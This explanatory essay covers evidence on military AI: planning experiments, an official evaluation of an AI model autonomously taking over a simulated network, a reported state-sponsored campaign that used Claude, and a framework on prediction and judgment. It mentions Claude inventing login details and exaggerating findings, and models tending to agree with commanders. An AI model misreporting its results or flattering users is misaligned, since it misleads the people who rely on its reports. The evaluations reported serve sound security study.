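### Planning against human staffs

Planning is easier to test, because an armed force can give the same problem to people and to software. The US Air Force did this in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH. In one, human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about ten seconds, though not all were workable. In a later round, human teams took about 19 minutes, and the Air Force judged 48 percent of their answers workable, compared with 97 percent for the best software.

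The software's speed advantage is too large to dispute easily. The quality comparison is weaker because the Air Force compared only the best software with human teams in general, and choosing the winner afterward makes any group look better than its average. The problems were also short, such as deciding which aircraft should deal with a new threat, and the score measured whether a plan could work, not whether it would beat an opponent who reacted.

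US Army researchers tried a language model called COA-GPT on a longer problem, a battle in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A game gives a clear score within minutes, but it leaves out most of what a staff worries about, including supplies, allies and false reports. No good public evidence yet shows whether a headquarters with AI writes better campaign plans than an equally skilled one without it.

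### Cyber operations

Official tests of AI hacking are better controlled than most battlefield evidence. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on a simulated attack against a company's network. The attack had 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

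Both models faced the same network, so the difference came from the models, not from more data or more hackers. But the network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows that AI can take over a weakly defended network by itself, which is a serious ability, but it is weaker evidence that AI could do the same to a military network that people are monitoring.

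One detailed account of a real operation comes from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details or exaggerated what it had found. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches misuse. It could see the attacks because the group used its service, but a military running its own model would leave no such record with a company. Armed forces say very little about their cyber operations, so the tests are better evidence of what AI can do than of what it has done in war.

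### Ruzic's three models of adoption

Ruzic thinks the quality of the software matters less than how quickly a force can field it, learn from combat and change it. In August 2026 he compared three ways of buying military AI:

- Western countries put safety, legal review and technical quality first. A program typically takes five to ten years, and the result is a small number of expensive systems.
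- Russia sends imperfect weapons to the front and improves them there. The Lancet's makers respond to operators' complaints within weeks, but the weapon depends on smuggled Western parts and gets little ethical oversight.
- China tries to combine advanced civilian technology with fast military use, through state control of industry and technical standards.

Ruzic treats Ukraine's wartime system separately from peacetime ways of buying weapons. Donors pay for urgent needs within days, a government program called Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks, and programmers work close to the units that use their software. He doubts that a country at peace could copy the whole system, because people accept its risks only when their country's survival is at stake. But he thinks other countries could adopt parts of it, such as sending engineers to work with combat units.

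The account of China is the least certain, since Ruzic infers it from exercises and official writings. The Russian case is better documented, but it does not show how much AI contributed, because a cheap drone that its makers improve every few weeks might do well with a human pilot too.

Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect. In his example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 attack drone that destroys one costs a tenth of that. The measure is useful, but the example assumes that the attack drone always hits. Even at the hit rate Russia claims, the cost per target rises to about $38,600. The example also leaves out the cost of the aircraft that find the attack drone's targets, while the Reaper can find its own.

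### Does cheap prediction make judgment more valuable?

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that AI would make people more important in war. In their view, AI makes prediction easier, which means using the data one has to fill in information one lacks. As prediction becomes easier, the things people need to use with it become more valuable. These are good data and *judgment*, which means deciding what matters and which mistakes would be worse.

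Suppose software estimates the probability, p, that a truck carries a missile launcher. Let M be the harm from letting a real launcher go and C the harm from hitting a civilian truck. A strike makes sense only if:

p × M > (1 − p) × C

If the two harms are equal, p has to be above 50 percent. If hitting civilians is four times as bad, p has to be above 80 percent. Better software gives a more reliable p, but someone still has to decide how C compares with M.

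Goldfarb and Lindsay use data and judgment to sort military tasks into four kinds:

| | Clear judgment | Difficult judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Machines can decide | Machines predict and people decide |
| Poor data | Automation is premature | People have to decide |

The evidence since then fits this table fairly well. A Shahed flying toward a city at night is easy to tell from most other things in the sky, and nobody doubts that it should be shot down, so Ukraine is considering interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects one. American planners told Manson that they would accept more errors from autonomous weapons in waters that civilian ships had left than in a city. In Minab the data were bad, so a faster system would only have produced the wrong answer sooner.

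The models of 2026 weaken the argument in one respect. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote mainly about software that recognizes patterns. Language models can now suggest what an enemy intends, propose courses of action and compare them, which looks much more like judgment. If a commander writes down which risks are acceptable, a model can apply those instructions to thousands of cases. Models can also help connect and clean data, which is making good data easier to obtain. But they can't recover facts nobody collected, and because they tend to agree with users, they are a poor check on a commander's mistaken assumptions.

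Judgment can also become more valuable without armed forces allowing more time for it. A commentary in The Jerusalem Post argues that AI makes command more demanding because officers must weigh legal and political questions faster. The officer who kept pressing "accept" and the 20 seconds spent on each name in Gaza suggest that some officers give these questions less thought under that pressure.

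Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected opponents to attack each other's data and judgment. Ruzic describes a Chinese idea called "dissipative warfare", which Wang Ronghui set out in the Chinese military's newspaper in 2023 and 2025. Ruzic says that, under this idea, the time Western forces spend on human review is a weakness to exploit. A force could cut the review to remove that weakness, but it would lose its best chance of noticing that a listed target had become a school.
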